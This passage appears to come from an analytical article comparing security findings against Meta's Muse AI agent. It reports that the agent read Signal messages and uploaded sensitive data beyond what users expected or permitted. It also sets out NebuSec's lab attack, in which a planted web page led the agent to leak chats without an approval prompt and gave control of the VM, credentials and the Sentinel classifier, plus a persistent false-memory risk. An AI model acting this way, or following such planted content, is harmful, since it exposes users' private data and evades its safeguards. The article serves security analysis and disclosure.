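The attacker needed Muse to open the page. Stealing the chats triggered no approval prompt, so the user had no chance to refuse. Full control of the VM included control of the stored credentials, the user's files and Sentinel.

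This was a laboratory test, not an attack on real users. The researchers stayed inside one user's VM and didn't break into the server underneath or reach anyone else's VM. NebuSec says Meta's Muse team had fixed every weakness it describes before the findings were published.

NebuSec did not escape from the VM, but that does not mean an escape was impossible. A criminal with the same control might have gone on to attack the server.

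Meta had not publicly confirmed the fixes or commented on the research by 21 November. NebuSec's statement that the weaknesses were fixed is reasonable evidence, because a company that depends on its reputation has little to gain from announcing fixes that others could show to be missing. But its statement covers only the weaknesses it found. It's also unclear whether anyone used them to reach real users' data before Meta fixed them.

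NebuSec said the attack succeeded even though each of Muse's controls worked as designed. If so, tightening those controls may not be enough. The result is consistent with the main weakness of Meta's layout, which is that the agent and the credentials depend on the same kernel. Fixing particular flaws doesn't change that layout, so a similar flaw could later expose the same things.

If an attacker had used the method on a real user, a false memory, such as a new address for a friend, could have remained even after the VM was repaired. To complete the clean-up, Meta would need a way to identify memories that neither the user nor the agent created.

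### The protections involved and the employees' reports

| Case | Protection involved | Meta's response | Closest report from employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mac app flaw | Security of the user's own computer and of the token for Muse | Fixed the app within a day | Muse reading Signal messages on an Apple laptop |
| Access to a user's VM | Not public, but perhaps resistance to planted instructions and approval prompts | Added a clearer warning and reportedly lowered the severity rating | None that clearly matches |
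| Shared chats | Secrecy of the link | Paused sharing | Sensitive information uploaded without permission, though these users had chosen to share |
| NebuSec's demonstration | Sentinel, and the boundary between the agent and the credentials | Fixed the weaknesses before publication, according to NebuSec | iCloud photos exposed, though that report mentions no attacker |

Of the four attacks, only NebuSec's definitely got through the protections Meta built around the agent. Wardle bypassed them by attacking the Mac app, which Meta released after publishing its security design. Claroc also bypassed them, finding private material in shared chats, on pages that users had deliberately created outside their VMs. Peter James exported Muse's files, which Meta called intended. As with the shared chats, the user had asked for the data to leave.

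None of the four is known to have crossed the boundary between a VM and Meta's servers, where engineers had hurried to fix the flaws that Koebler described. This is mildly encouraging, since Meta offers its largest bounty for such an escape and millions of people could have looked for one, but it isn't strong evidence that the boundary is sound. A researcher who reports an escape privately may have to stay silent until Meta has fixed it, and a criminal would have no reason to publish one. The September flaw is also too poorly documented to rule out completely that it allowed an escape.

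The outside findings that most closely match the employees' complaints involve the Mac. In Reuters' Signal test, Muse used permissions from its setup in an unexpected way, and Wardle showed that malware could take over an app with similarly broad permissions. Fixing the flaw Wardle demonstrated left those permissions in place, so Muse could still read more than its user expected. Users can reduce both risks by denying the app access to the screen and local files.

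In both NebuSec's result and the iCloud report, private data went somewhere it shouldn't have. A classifier that blocked every malicious web page would have stopped NebuSec's attack, but it would not have protected the iCloud photos, because that case apparently involved no attacker.

The shared chats match the employees' complaints least well. An employee objected that Muse had uploaded sensitive information without permission, but in Claroc's cases the user wanted to share something. Employees testing the feature would have been unlikely to notice the problem, because the link opened for the colleague they sent it to, as they expected.
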